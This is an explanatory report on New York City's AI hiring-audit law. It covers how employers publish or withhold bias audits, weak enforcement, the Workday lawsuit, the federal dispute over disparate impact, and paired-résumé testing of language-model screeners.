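| All | 391 | 18 (5%) | 13 (3%) |

Eleven employers had posted both an audit and a notice, seven had posted only an audit, and two had posted only a notice. The two with only a notice are the closest the study came to finding a violation, since an employer that announces an AEDT presumably thinks the law applies to it. But they may have posted their audits somewhere the students did not look.

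The documents were hard to find. Students clicked through an average of 17 pages when searching for notices and 19 when searching for audit reports, and often ran out of time. Employers had put the documents in website footers, FAQs and drop-down menus, among privacy policies and diversity statements. Only 31% of the documents students flagged as possible audit reports were audit reports. One employer had posted an audit beneath a long disclaimer saying its tool was not an AEDT. Others said they did not rely solely on such tools, but the law still applies if the tool outweighs every other factor.

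Most of the sampled companies had recently hired Cornell graduates, so the jobs were mainly professional ones and the sample was not typical of New York employers. Hiring software may be more or less common among other employers. The researchers' sampling list also included employers whose audits they had found in a pilot search that summer. This probably raised the share with an audit, so 5% may be too high even for this kind of employer.

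Consumer Reports, a non-profit that tests products, then emailed the employers to ask whether the students had missed anything. Of the 26 that completed the survey, 23 said that the law did not apply to them. Two of the other three supplied audits that the students had not found. The third said that it used AEDTs elsewhere but had stopped using them for jobs in New York City to comply. Fewer than one in ten employers replied, and those with something to hide had little reason to reply, so the 23 answers are not good evidence of how many employers are exempt. They do confirm that employers decide for themselves whether the law applies and usually decide that it does not.

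### Null compliance

An employer without a visible audit or notice may still be following the law, so the students' results cannot show that 95% of the employers were breaking it. The researchers use the term "null compliance" for situations in which no one outside a company can tell whether an audit is unlawfully missing or lawfully absent. They list seven possible explanations for an employer having no visible audit or notice. The right-hand column shows how the city's rules apply to each.

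| Explanation | Is the employer breaking the law? |
|---|---|
| It does not use an AEDT | No |
| It uses one but has not heard of the law | Yes |
| It has decided that its tool is exempt | Only if it is wrong |
| It accepts that the law applies but is still looking for or waiting on an auditor | Yes, if it is already using the tool |
| It has an audit but has decided that posting it is too risky | Yes, if it uses the tool |
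| It has an audit and sends its notices by email or post | Not by sending notices this way, but it must still post the audit summary |
| It has posted the documents where they are hard to find | Depends on where they are and how it has labelled them |

Null compliance makes it impossible to calculate a compliance rate, because no one knows how many employers use tools that the law covers. Of the 267 employers with openings in the city, 14 had posted an audit. The compliance rate would be 100% if only those 14 used such a tool, but about 10% if half of the 267 did.

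Some audits also come from companies that had no duty to publish them. In the pilot search, five of the 19 reports came from vendors. Cautious employers may also audit exempt tools. Counting these reports as compliance would make the law look more effective than it is. Voluntary reports may also make the published results look better, since a vendor with no duty to publish has little reason to advertise a bad result.

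### Evidence that employers withhold bad results

Selective compliance means auditing or publishing more often when the result is likely to be favourable. The impact ratios in *Null Compliance* first suggested that this was happening. Only nine of the 386 ratios in the 13 distinct reports, or 2.3%, were below 0.8. (The paper gives the share above 0.8 as 96%, but these counts make it nearly 98%.) The researchers think it unlikely that almost none of the employers' tools fell below 0.8, and suggest that employers may be more likely to share good results or that some of the figures may be wrong.

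One reason for their doubt is that auditors told Groves and colleagues in interviews that many tools on the market, perhaps most, violate the four-fifths rule. It is unclear what the auditors counted as a violation. They may have counted any tool with even one low ratio among 20 or 30. If so, the published results are no better than what the auditors described, because 53% of the audits that Gerchick and colleagues later collected had at least one low ratio. If the auditors meant that tools often have low ratios for large groups, such as all Black applicants, the published results may indeed be unusually good.

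*Null Compliance* found nine low ratios in 13 reports. These could all have come from one report (8%) or from nine different ones (69%), so they do not conflict with the 53%, which also comes from a larger and later sample. The 53% shows that many employers publish low ratios, so selective publication must be far from complete.

Better evidence comes from auditors with first-hand knowledge, who said that clients had paid for an audit of a tool covered by the law and then declined to post the audit. The researchers do not report how many clients did this, what the audits found or why the clients kept them private.

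One employer took down an audit it had posted. Other researchers had saved a copy, which shows ratios below 0.8 for two demographic groups. The employer did not respond to questions and may have stopped using the tool in the city. But DCWP's rule requires employers to leave the summary up for six months after they last use a tool, and the city had been enforcing the law for less than four months when the students began their search. If the law covered the tool and the employer had used it since enforcement began, the removal came too early.

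*Null Compliance* reports that its data are "fully consistent" with selective publication but cannot prove it. Based on the auditors' accounts, some employers very likely withhold audits, but no one has measured how often they do so or how much worse the missing results are.

### Fines against lawsuits

An employer that uses a tool without posting an audit risks a fine of up to $1,500 a day, or $547,500 for one violation that continues for a year. The law does not specify whether each tool, job posting or applicant counts as a separate violation. Counting each applicant would make the maximum much higher.

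An employer that posts a low ratio gives potential plaintiffs evidence for a discrimination case. JD Supra's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use* warns that audit data could support a disparate-impact claim under the state's amended human rights law. Even a ratio above 0.8 does not prevent a lawsuit.

The cost of a lawsuit varies widely. In 2023, the tutoring company iTutorGroup paid $365,000 to settle an EEOC case over software that automatically rejected older applicants, which is less than the maximum fine for a year. Other cases could cost far more. JD Supra's *AI-Assisted Hiring in 2026* describes an age-discrimination suit over AI hiring in which the court let workers with similar claims join a collective action. That increased the potential damages and the pressure to settle before the court had ruled on the merits. Both cases concerned age, which a New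 York audit does not cover, so they don't show how risky it is to publish an audit.

The employer's decision depends on how likely each cost is. Suppose posting a low ratio would raise the chance of a $5 million lawsuit by one percentage point, an expected cost of $50,000. An employer that cared only about money would keep the audit private unless it faced more than a 9% chance of the maximum fine.

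The federal part of this threat has shrunk as the government has turned against disparate-impact claims. *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, by former EEOC chair Burrows (2026), describes this change as an attack on a basic civil rights protection. Employers now have less reason to fear that the EEOC will use their audits against them, which should make publishing a little less risky, though they still face private plaintiffs and state law.

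Employers can also avoid the choice between a fine and a lawsuit. An employer that never commissions an audit has no bad result to hide. One that receives a bad result can reduce the tool's weight in its decisions until the law no longer applies, or stop using the tool in New York City. Both changes are lawful if the employer actually makes them, and they might help applicants by limiting a biased tool's influence. But the employer may replace the tool with human reviewers, whose selection rates no one has to publish.

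DLA Piper suggests that employers consider having outside lawyers conduct a "privileged review" of their existing audits. Legal privilege generally lets an employer withhold such a review from its opponents in court. The firm presents the review as a way to find and correct mistakes before the city does, which is legitimate. But an employer could also use it to preview a new audit before deciding whether to go ahead with it.

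### How selection changes the public record

Even if employers publish only a small share of their audits, the published results can be representative, as long as good and bad results are equally likely to appear. If good results are more likely to appear, the published audits overstate the share of tools that pass. Suppose that employers in the city use 100 tools, of which 50 would pass some standard, such as having no ratio below 0.8, and 50 would fail. Employers publish audits for 20% of the passing tools and 2% of the failing ones. The public then sees ten passing audits and one failing audit, so about 91% of the published audits pass although only half of the tools do.

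The general formula is:

> share of published audits that pass = (P × a) ÷ (P × a + F × b)

P is the number of tools that pass, and F is the number that fail. Employers publish audits for a share a of the passing tools and a share b of the failing tools. The table keeps the same publication rates and varies the number of tools that pass.

| Tools that would pass, out of 100 | Passing audits published | Failing audits published | Share of published audits that pass |
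|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4 | 1.6 | 71% |
| 50 | 10 | 1 | 91% |
| 80 | 16 | 0.4 | 98% |

A reader who sees that 91% of published audits pass can't calculate the share of all audited tools that pass without knowing how often employers publish passing and failing audits. If employers published both at the same rate, that share would also be 91%.

Changes over time are just as hard to interpret. Suppose the city starts to fine employers, and the publication rate for failing tools rises from 2% to 10%. In the example with 50 passing tools, the public would see ten passing audits and five failing ones, and the share that pass would drop from 91% to 67%. Hiring software would appear to have become more biased, although the only change was that employers published more of their failing audits. A rising pass rate could mean either that employers had improved their tools or that more of them were keeping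 bad results private.

### The Comptroller's review

The chance of a fine depends on DCWP. The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, examined DCWP's enforcement of the law from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective" in a report dated 2 December 2025. *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, by Timko and Schmidt, gives the fullest account of the audit. Both authors write for DCI, an auditor that sells its services to employers worried about enforcement.

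DCWP relied mainly on complaints to find violations. To test how well that worked, the Comptroller's staff called 311, the city's information line, and tried to report problems with hiring tools. According to DLA Piper, 75% of the test calls never reached DCWP. Callers were often sent to other agencies, and one was told to complain to the employer they were trying to report. Most of the calls do not appear in the city's records as complaints about AEDTs. The news site Hoodline (2026) reports that DCWP received only two complaints about AEDTs during the period.

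Misrouted calls can explain only part of that low number, because applicants rarely know that software has screened them or how much weight the employer gave its score. The blog 100 Percent Bronx (2025) reposted a newsletter in which the Comptroller says that DCWP had trouble spotting violations when employers disclosed neither their use of AI nor an audit. Complaints are a poor way to find these employers, which are the ones that null compliance hides.

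DCWP had also reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, involving audit quality, auditor independence, data and methods, and public posting. One company can have several violations, so fewer than 17 companies may be involved. The count of violations may still be too low, because many published audits lack the required date of first use.

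All 32 companies came from lists of employers with published audits, compiled by Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union, so neither review of these companies covers employers that published nothing. DCWP reviewed the published audits without using its own "Enforcement Workbook", a formal procedure for such reviews, or consulting the city's technology office.

Mayuga (2025), who ran DCWP at the time, told the city council in *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga* that the agency was "not a subject matter expert in artificial intelligence or discrimination issues" and had received no new resources to make up for that lack of expertise. Mayuga described an "education-first approach" and said that the agency had not received a significant number of complaints.

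DCWP replied to the Comptroller that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that limited resources had led it to rely on complaints. The lack of evidence means little, because most test complaints were misrouted and the agency rarely looked for violations itself. DCWP accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised clearer complaint instructions, better tracking and staff training, help from the technology office, and more thorough reviews that could include interviews and demonstrations of the tools.

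It declined to study why complaints were so rare or to set up a way to find violations without them. It also declined to fully investigate the potential violations the Comptroller had identified, though it said it might review some. The reforms it accepted should improve complaint handling and the checking of published audits, but they would do much less to uncover employers that use a tool and publish nothing.

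DCWP may have more power to look for such employers than it has used. *Null Compliance* stated in 2024 that the law did not let the agency start its own investigations. Timko and Schmidt report the Comptroller's view that the law allows proactive enforcement but that DCWP rarely attempts it. The Comptroller is probably right, since DCWP blamed a lack of resources rather than a lack of authority. Its investigators could start with leads the Comptroller's staff used, such as federal discrimination cases and consumer complaints that name a vendor or an employer.

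### Enforcement under new leadership

DCWP's enforcement became much more aggressive in 2026. Mayor Zohran Mamdani took office in January and chose Sam Levine, who had led consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, to run DCWP. *New York City DCWP Adopts Aggressive Enforcement Posture Under New Leadership* (2026), an April briefing by the law firm Gibson Dunn, describes new rules, lawsuits and settlements over hidden fees, subscriptions and workers' pay, but does not mention Local Law 144. In February, DCWP announced action to protect job seekers from employment agencies that charged illegal fees to find them work.

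In May, Commissioner Samuel A.A. Levine gave the city council a long list of enforcement actions from his first months (*Testimony of Commissioner Samuel A.A. Levine*, 2026). The list included a settlement of more than $5 million with three delivery apps and one of $1.5 million with fast-food franchisees, but nothing under Local Law 144. The agency had 409 staff and permission to employ 561, the most in its history. If it fills those posts, it will find it harder to cite a lack of resources.

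In August, a Washington Legal Foundation briefing (2026) on AI regulation in employment still presented the Comptroller's review, then more than eight months old, as the main development in New York City.

In the autumn, Levine set out an AI strategy that emphasized enforcing existing laws, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections*, and he spoke at a council hearing on AI in October. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's alert from November, lists algorithmic decision-making among DCWP's priorities and notes that the agency now has a Research and Analytics Division to support complex investigations. It advises companies to inventory their automated employment decision tools. The advice suggests that the firm's lawyers think enforcement is more likely, and that prospect may persuade some employers to publish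 their audits.

New York City Council's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) also orders a study of such tools. The study concerns their effects on city employees, so it will not show how many private employers use tools that Local Law 144 covers.

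## What a disparity does and does not show about discrimination

If an employer has complete records, a large sample and an honest auditor, and publishes the results, the impact ratio accurately measures how often the tool advances each group. It is still a poor guide to whether the tool treats applicants fairly, because a fair tool can have a low ratio and an unfair tool can have a ratio of 1.

### Low ratios without unfair treatment

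A firm of electricians receives applications from 200 men and 200 women for a job that requires a licence. Of the applicants, 120 men and 60 women have one. The firm's screening tool rejects everyone without a licence and advances half of the rest, 60 men and 30 women. The impact ratio for women is 0.5 among all applicants and 1.0 among licensed applicants.

The second figure is better if the job really requires the licence. If the firm were hiring a receptionist, the licence requirement would itself be the unfair barrier, and comparing only licensed applicants would hide it. The employer in *Griggs* required a high school education or a passing score on a general intelligence test, and the Supreme Court found that neither was significantly related to doing the job well. Comparing only the applicants who met those requirements would have hidden the disparity the requirements caused. Someone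 therefore has to decide which requirements are justified before choosing which applicants to compare, because the impact ratio doesn't show whether a requirement is justified.

Statistics about a whole workforce are even harder to interpret. *Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio* (1989) concerned an Alaskan salmon company where most cannery workers were nonwhite and most other workers were white. The Supreme Court held that this imbalance alone was not enough to start a disparate-impact case, because it could have many innocent causes. The workers had to identify the specific practice responsible. A New York audit does better because it compares applicants and isolates a single tool. But it doesn't show which part of the tool causes a gap, so a reader can't tell whether the gap comes from requiring a necessary licence or from screening for an irrelevant keyword.

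### Equal selection rates that hide unfairness

Suppose that 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and that half of each group could do it well. A tool advances 40 men and 40 women.

| Applicants | Applied | Advanced | Share advanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qualified men | 50 | 36 | 72% |
| Unqualified men | 50 | 4 | 8% |
| Qualified women | 50 | 20 | 40% |
| Unqualified women | 50 | 20 | 40% |

The impact ratio is 1.0, but the tool selects well among men and no better than chance among women. A qualified man has a 72% chance of advancing, and a qualified woman only 40%. This could happen if the tool learned from the records of a mostly male workforce and the signs of a good candidate differ between men and women. Personnel psychologists call this difference in predictive accuracy differential validity.

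This also hurts the employer, because half of the women it advances can't do the job, compared with a tenth of the men. A manager who sees only those results might conclude that women are worse at the job, even though the male and female applicants were equally qualified.

Equal selection rates can also hide unfairness when one group is better qualified. If 80 of 100 women and 40 of 100 men could do the job, and a tool advanced 40 qualified people from each group, the ratio would again be 1.0, even though every qualified man advanced and only half of the qualified women did.

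In either case, the 1978 Guidelines would not have required the employer to validate the tool, because it had no adverse impact. A qualified woman whom the tool rejected would have no difference in selection rates to cite in a disparate-impact case.

### Validation and errors by group

The 1978 Guidelines recognize three kinds of validation. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law, summarizes them in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026). Criterion-related validation uses data to show that scores predict or correlate with important parts of job performance. Content validation shows that the test represents important parts of the job. Construct validation shows that the test measures a characteristic, such as spatial reasoning, that matters for doing the job well.

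These methods and the other evidence that would fill the gap need different data.

| Evidence | What it shows | Does it need data on job performance? |
|---|---|---|
| Impact ratio | How often the tool advances each group | No |
| Content validation | Whether the test represents the work | No, but it needs a careful study of the job |
| Construct validation | Whether the test measures a characteristic that matters for the job | Usually, to show that the characteristic matters |
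| Criterion-related validation | Whether scores predict performance | Yes |
| Error rates by group | How often the tool rejects qualified people or advances unqualified ones | Yes, or another measure of who is qualified |
| Search for a less discriminatory tool | Whether another tool works as well with a smaller gap | Yes, to compare how well the tools work |

A validation study would detect the problem in the example only if it tested the tool separately for each group. Of the 80 people the tool advances, 56 (70%) are qualified, compared with 50% of all applicants. A study that combined men and women would therefore find that the tool works, although it is useless for women.

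Employers have performance data only for the people they hire. If the employer in the example hired all 80, it could see that 36 of the 40 men and 20 of the 40 women did well, which should alert it to the problem. But it could not calculate how many qualified people the tool had rejected, because it would never observe the other 14 qualified men and 30 qualified women at work.

One solution is to test a random sample of the rejected applicants. If the employer gave a realistic work task to 30 rejected men and 30 rejected women, it should find about 7 qualified men and 15 qualified women. Testing them would cost far less than hiring them and would not rely on supervisors' ratings, which may be biased. A tool that accurately predicts biased ratings would reproduce the bias and still appear valid. The task is useful only if it represents the job, so it needs content validation as well.

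New York's rule requires none of this evidence. Small employers would struggle to produce it for each of 14 groups, but a vendor with many customers could test its tool on larger samples, at least for the larger groups.

### Searching for an equally good tool

Even a valid tool may cause more disparity than necessary. Suppose an employer tries two versions of a tool on 500 men and 500 women. Each version advances 200 people, and the employer then gives all of them a work task.

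| Version | Men advanced | Women advanced | Impact ratio | Passed the work task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 120 | 80 | 0.67 | 150 of 200 |
| B | 106 | 94 | 0.89 | 148 of 200 |

Version B has a much smaller gap and works almost as well. The difference of two people could easily be due to chance. If the results are treated as separate samples, the employer would need about 30,000 people from each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of one percentage point.

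The outcome of a lawsuit would therefore depend on how strictly the court interprets "equally effective". If a small difference in results is enough to rule out version B, rejected applicants will rarely be able to show that a better tool was available. If the court accepts differences too small to matter to the business, the employer should have adopted version B. The employer or vendor can also run this comparison much more easily than a rejected applicant, who can't adjust the tool or see other people's scores. An audit rule could require the company to describe the alternatives it tried and their results.

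### Age and disability

New York's audit covers only sex, race and ethnicity, so a tool could reject every applicant over 50 and still have ratios of 1. Adding age would be fairly simple if employers collected dates of birth separately and hid them from recruiters. The auditor could then compare applicants aged 40 and over with younger ones, since federal protection begins at 40. Narrower age bands would be better, because a tool that favours applicants in their forties and rejects those in their sixties could have a ratio close to 1 for the over-40 group as a whole.

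Disability is harder to audit because federal law generally bars employers from asking about disabilities before making a job offer, and because a single disability category would combine people whom the same tool affects very differently. A timed typing test may disadvantage someone with a hand injury but not someone who is deaf. An overall ratio would be less informative than testing the tool with people who have particular disabilities and checking whether it penalizes signs of illness, such as a gap in work history.

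### What happens before and after the tool

New York's audits cover one tool at a time and do not count people who never saw the job advertisement. The table shows a hypothetical year of hiring at a large employer, starting with equal numbers of suitable men and women. Each row is a stage, and its impact ratio compares the shares of women and men who passed that stage.

| Stage | Men | Women | Ratio at this stage | Ratio since the start |
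|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suitable people in the area | 100,000 | 100,000 | – | 1.00 |
| Saw the advertisement | 50,000 | 40,000 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Applied | 5,000 | 3,600 | 0.90 | 0.72 |
| Passed the résumé screener | 2,500 | 1,800 | 1.00 | 0.72 |
| Passed the video interview tool | 1,000 | 630 | 0.88 | 0.63 |
| Received an offer from a recruiter | 200 | 100 | 0.79 | 0.50 |

Audits of the two tools would report ratios of 1.00 and 0.88, both above the four-fifths threshold. The ratio for the whole selection process, from application to offer, is 0.69. Suitable women in the area were half as likely as suitable men to receive an offer.

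A study of the whole process would also show where to look for the cause. Here the largest gaps are in who saw the advertisement and in the recruiters' decisions, and a New York audit examines neither. To measure the gap in who saw the advertisement, the employer would need data from the advertising platform. Some of the difference in applications may also reflect people's own preferences. A plaintiff would need the figures for each step as well as the total, because federal law requires the plaintiff to identify the particular practice that caused the disparity, unless the parts of the process can't be separated for analysis.

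### Mobley v. Workday

A California lawsuit is testing who is responsible when a vendor's tool screens applicants for many employers. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued the software company Workday in February 2023. He alleges that he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies using its AI hiring tools and that all of them rejected him. BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026) reports that some rejections allegedly came within hours. Workday denies wrongdoing, saying that its tools assess only qualifications and that its customers make the decisions.

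According to Law and the Workplace's *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage* (2025), Mobley argued that Workday was liable as the employers' "agent", not as his prospective employer, and in July 2024 the court let his disparate-impact claims proceed. The judge, Rita Lin, dismissed the claim that Workday intended to discriminate.

In May 2025, Lin provisionally approved a nationwide age-discrimination collective, a group lawsuit that people have to opt into. She found that Mobley had sufficiently alleged a common policy of using Workday's system to "score, sort, rank, or screen applicants", according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025). In March 2026, she rejected Workday's argument that job applicants cannot bring disparate-impact claims under the federal age-discrimination law, HR Dive reported. That July, she refused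 to let Workday appeal that ruling before the case ends, according to Mealey's *Interlocutory Appeal Denied In AI Hiring Age Bias Collective Lawsuit* (2026).

Her ruling of 22 June 2026 matters most for vendors. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* that under California law Workday can be directly liable for what it does on an employer's behalf, whether or not the employer is liable. The law can also apply to applicants in other states because Workday allegedly designs and runs the tools from its California headquarters. New York's audit law, by contrast, puts no duties on vendors.

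Lin also allowed a claim that the software screens out people with disabilities through "proxy indicators" such as gaps in employment, as Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) reports. She dismissed a claim of discrimination against Asian Americans because the plaintiffs had not followed the procedure for adding it. These rulings decide which claims can proceed, and no court has found that Workday's tools discriminated against anyone.

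On 14 September 2026, the plaintiffs asked to represent nationwide classes of applicants. They cited a Workday witness's testimony that employers received more than 356 million applications through the company's recruiting software in 2024 and made more than 27 million offers, about one for every 13 applications.

Workday opposed the request on 10 November and asked Lin to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people have joined. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarizes its main arguments:

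- There is no evidence that its AI features scored or screened the overwhelming majority of those people.
- The plaintiffs challenge three features, which two different companies built and which each customer switches on and configures for itself.
- The plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data that Workday handed over does not include it.
- The plaintiffs report the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had enabled a challenged feature and from nearly 500 that had not.

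The last argument is weaker than it looks because, with 13 applications for every offer, most applicants would expect rejection or silence from either set of employers, even if the features were biased. A more informative test would compare the gap between the groups' selection rates at employers that use the features with the gap at employers that do not.

The first and third arguments are more serious. Applicants rarely know which software an employer used on them, and without age data no one can calculate an impact ratio for older applicants. The plaintiffs might estimate ages from graduation dates, but some people leave those off their résumés or graduate late. An audit law that covered age and required a record of which applicants each tool had scored would supply the missing evidence. The hearing on both motions is set for 9 March 2027.

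### The constitutional argument against disparate impact

The EEOC backed Mobley earlier in the case, but the federal government now opposes the disparate-impact theory his claims rely on. In its opinion of 9 June 2026, the Office of Legal Counsel told the EEOC that its guidelines on disparate impact, including those of 1978, are unconstitutional. The opinion concerns Title VII, the part of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 that covers employment.

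The argument starts from the principle that the Constitution guarantees equal treatment by the government, not equal results. Nearly every job requirement has a disparate impact on some group, so an employer that could be liable for the impact alone has a reason to adjust its decisions by race until the disparity disappears. The government may not itself discriminate by race, and according to the opinion, it also may not pressure employers to do so.

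The opinion's main example is *Ricci v. DeStefano*. New Haven's fire department gave a promotion exam on which white firefighters did better than others. The city threw out the results because it feared a disparate-impact lawsuit, and the firefighters who lost their chance at promotion sued.

The Office of Legal Counsel does not conclude that disparate-impact claims must disappear. It would allow them as a way of detecting practices that are likely to involve intentional discrimination, with three limits:

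1. Tests and other job requirements are presumed to be job-related, and an employer need only show that a practice is a reasonable way to serve a valid business purpose.
2. Plaintiffs must prove that the specific practice caused the disparity.
3. Plaintiffs must identify an alternative that has less impact and is equally effective, taking its cost into account. If its effectiveness is reasonably debatable, the employer wins.

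The third limit would probably let the employer in the earlier example keep version A, because it is debatable whether the difference between 148 and 150 passes matters. The first limit would make validation largely unnecessary. The opinion calls the existing validation rules overbearing and counts 34 "essential" items of documentation for a criterion-related study, 19 for content validation and 25 for construct validation.

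It also objects to the calculation itself. Employers often can't know whether a procedure has adverse impact until they compare results by race, so in its view the guidelines bring race into the evaluation of nearly every employment practice. The same objection applies to New York's audits, which also sort applicants by race. The city can reasonably answer that its law sets no minimum ratio and does not require an employer to change anyone's result.

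### The reply from former officials

On 1 July 2026, a group of former EEOC leaders and other practitioners, including former chairs Charlotte Burrows and Jenny Yang, called the opinion "legally flawed". Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026) sets out their arguments. They point out that since 1964 Title VII has also banned practices that "deprive or tend to deprive" people of job opportunities, and that this ban is not limited to intentional discrimination. They add that the Supreme Court has long enforced the bans on disparate treatment and disparate impact together.

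They criticize the opinion for relying on Justice Scalia's separate opinion in *Ricci*, which no other justice joined, and on *Louisiana v. Callais*, a 2026 case about drawing congressional districts by race. They also say the opinion offers no evidence that the guidelines push employers into race-based decisions. Finally, they describe disparate-impact law as "one of the few legal guardrails" on automated hiring and warn that the opinion would let employers use AI tools that no one has properly validated.

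The opinion is right that employers have an incentive to manage their numbers, as New Haven did in *Ricci*. But the Court ruled against New Haven, holding that an employer may not take race-based action to avoid a disparate-impact lawsuit unless it has strong evidence that it would lose one. The law therefore already limits the response that worries the Office of Legal Counsel. The opinion answers that New Haven felt the pressure even though it was not liable, but one case can't show how many other employers respond in the same way.

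The presumption that tests are job-related is the weakest part of the opinion. *Wards Cove* left the burden of persuasion on this issue with plaintiffs, but Congress overrode that part of the decision in 1991, and the statute now requires the employer to "demonstrate" that a practice with disparate impact is job-related and consistent with business necessity. A presumption in the employer's favour would undo much of that change.

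### Where the law stands

Because the opinion does not bind the courts, rejected applicants can still sue under Title VII, and states and cities can enforce their own laws, some of which are stricter. The opinion does not extend to age claims, because courts applying the Constitution scrutinize age classifications less strictly than racial ones. Its reasoning therefore threatens the age claims in *Mobley* less than the race claims.

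The EEOC revoked its affirmative-action guidelines in July 2026 and withdrew its guidance on using arrest and conviction records in hiring that autumn, according to Law360's *EEOC Eliminates Long-Standing Criminal History Guidance*. It has also proposed abolishing the EEO-1 form.

The 1978 Guidelines were still in force in early December 2026, as far as public reports show. The EEOC plans to rescind them in two parts, according to National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026). The first part covers the interpretive rules, including the instructions for validation. The agency planned to issue this rescission in November 2026 without public comment, effective January 2027. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that it had gone to the White House for review by October, but no final rule appears to have followed. The second part covers record-keeping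 and requires public comment first.

Rescinding the interpretive rules would remove the EEOC's standard method for justifying a test, but employers would still have to justify any test that has a disparate impact. They would also lose some protection, because courts have long accepted validation under the Guidelines as a way to prove business necessity. Judges may keep using the same principles, which come from decades of research and case law. The EEOC has said that its rescission would not affect how the other agencies that adopted the Guidelines apply them.

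New York's audits would continue, because the city wrote the formula for the impact ratio into its own rule.

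## Testing language models that screen applicants

New York's formula works best for a tool that stays the same between audits, such as a scoring model that a vendor trains on past hiring decisions and can then leave unchanged. A large language model (LLM), the type of system behind ChatGPT, needs no training on hiring data. The employer gives it a job description, a résumé and written instructions (a prompt), and it returns a score, a yes or no, or a few sentences about the candidate.

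### Prompts, updates and summaries

An employer can change how an LLM screens people by rewriting the prompt or even the job advertisement. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) tested models that anyone can download and found that inclusive wording in an advertisement gave non-white candidates an advantage, while wording about cultural fit put them at a disadvantage. Two employers could therefore get opposite biases from the same model, and these could cancel out in an audit that pooled their results.

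The vendor can also replace the model. If it does so a month after the audit, the employer's published ratio describes software the employer no longer uses. Sharma and Molamohammadi (2026), in *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution*, point out that vendors continually update and retrain their software, while the law treats one audit a year as enough. Vendors may not keep old versions and employers may not record their settings, so an auditor may be unable to rerun the tool that rejected a past applicant.

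Some employers have an LLM summarize résumés instead of scoring them. In *Bias in the Tails*, Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) looked for bias in the wording of such summaries. They had four models write nearly a million summaries of invented résumés, changing only the name, and separated the sentences that stated facts from the one that evaluated the candidate. The facts stayed largely the same. The evaluations varied slightly with the name, mostly in a small number of extreme cases, but no group consistently received better ones.

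An impact ratio can miss the effect of names on individual applicants. Suppose that replacing a white name with a Black one on each résumé improves the result for 50 of 1,000 applicants and worsens it for another 50. The selection rates are equal, although the name changed the result for 100 people.

A recruiter who reads a model's output may not correct its bias. In a University of Washington study, 528 people showed little bias when they chose between job candidates on their own, but mirrored the bias of simulated AI recommendations when they received them.

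### Several firms behind one decision

One firm's software may extract facts from résumés, another's may rank the applicants, and the employer may then set the cut-off. Sharma and Molamohammadi argue that each part can look fair when tested alone while the combination discriminates.

Suppose one vendor's parser, the program that turns a résumé into a table of facts, correctly leaves the "current employer" field blank for people who are out of work. Another vendor's ranking model advances half of the men and half of the women with complete records, but rejects everyone with a blank field. If 10% of the men and 30% of the women are out of work, the combined system advances 45% of men and 35% of women, an impact ratio of 0.78. Both vendors could still report good test results, because the parser makes no mistakes and the ranking model advances men and women with complete records at equal rates.

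Correcting the disparity is also difficult. The employer is legally responsible but usually can't change the ranking model. The vendor can, but may not know the employer's settings. Sharma and Molamohammadi note that vendors can also decline to take part in a New York audit by citing trade secrets. They want contracts to specify who must fix a disparity, and firms to log which model version and settings produced each decision. The European Union's AI Act, unlike New York's law, imposes duties on both the provider and the employer.

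Their paper reviews research and laws and does not test a hiring system. It argues that no firm could see enough to audit the whole hiring chain, even if every firm cooperated. That seems too pessimistic about finding a disparity, though not about tracing its cause. An auditor with black-box access to the employer's live system could submit résumés and see which ones get through it.

### The paired test

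Social scientists have tested human employers this way for decades, in what they call correspondence experiments. In the best-known one, published in 2004, the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with invented résumés. Résumés with distinctively white names received 50% more callbacks than those with distinctively Black names. Patrick Kline, Evan Rose and Christopher Walters later sent about 83,000 applications to 108 of the largest American companies. Black names lowered the contact rate by 2.1 percentage points, according to *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026).

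An employer would notice two identical résumés, so field researchers have to vary them. An LLM that handles each request separately has no memory of the first copy, so an auditor can submit exact duplicates:

1. Choose a job advertisement and a résumé.
2. Make two copies that differ only in a signal of race or sex, usually the name.
3. Submit each copy separately with the same prompt, and record the decision.
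4. Repeat with many résumés, jobs and names.
5. Count the pairs in which the two copies received different decisions.

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, followed this procedure with 24,024 pairs for each of 14 models. Pairs in which both copies advance, or neither does, contribute nothing to the gap. If *b* is the number of pairs in which only the white name advances, *c* the number in which only the Black name does, and *N* the total:

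> gap = (b − c) ÷ N

For GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model from 2023, *b* was 953 and *c* was 443, so white names had an advantage of 510/24,024, or 2.12 percentage points. McNemar's test checks whether chance could explain the imbalance:

> χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² ÷ (b + c)

A value above 3.84 is statistically significant at the 5% level. Here it is about 186.

The test avoids three problems with New York's audits. The auditor chooses the name, so no demographic data are missing. An employer with few applicants can still run thousands of pairs. The results also come from the tool itself, whereas some of the city's audits used random scores.

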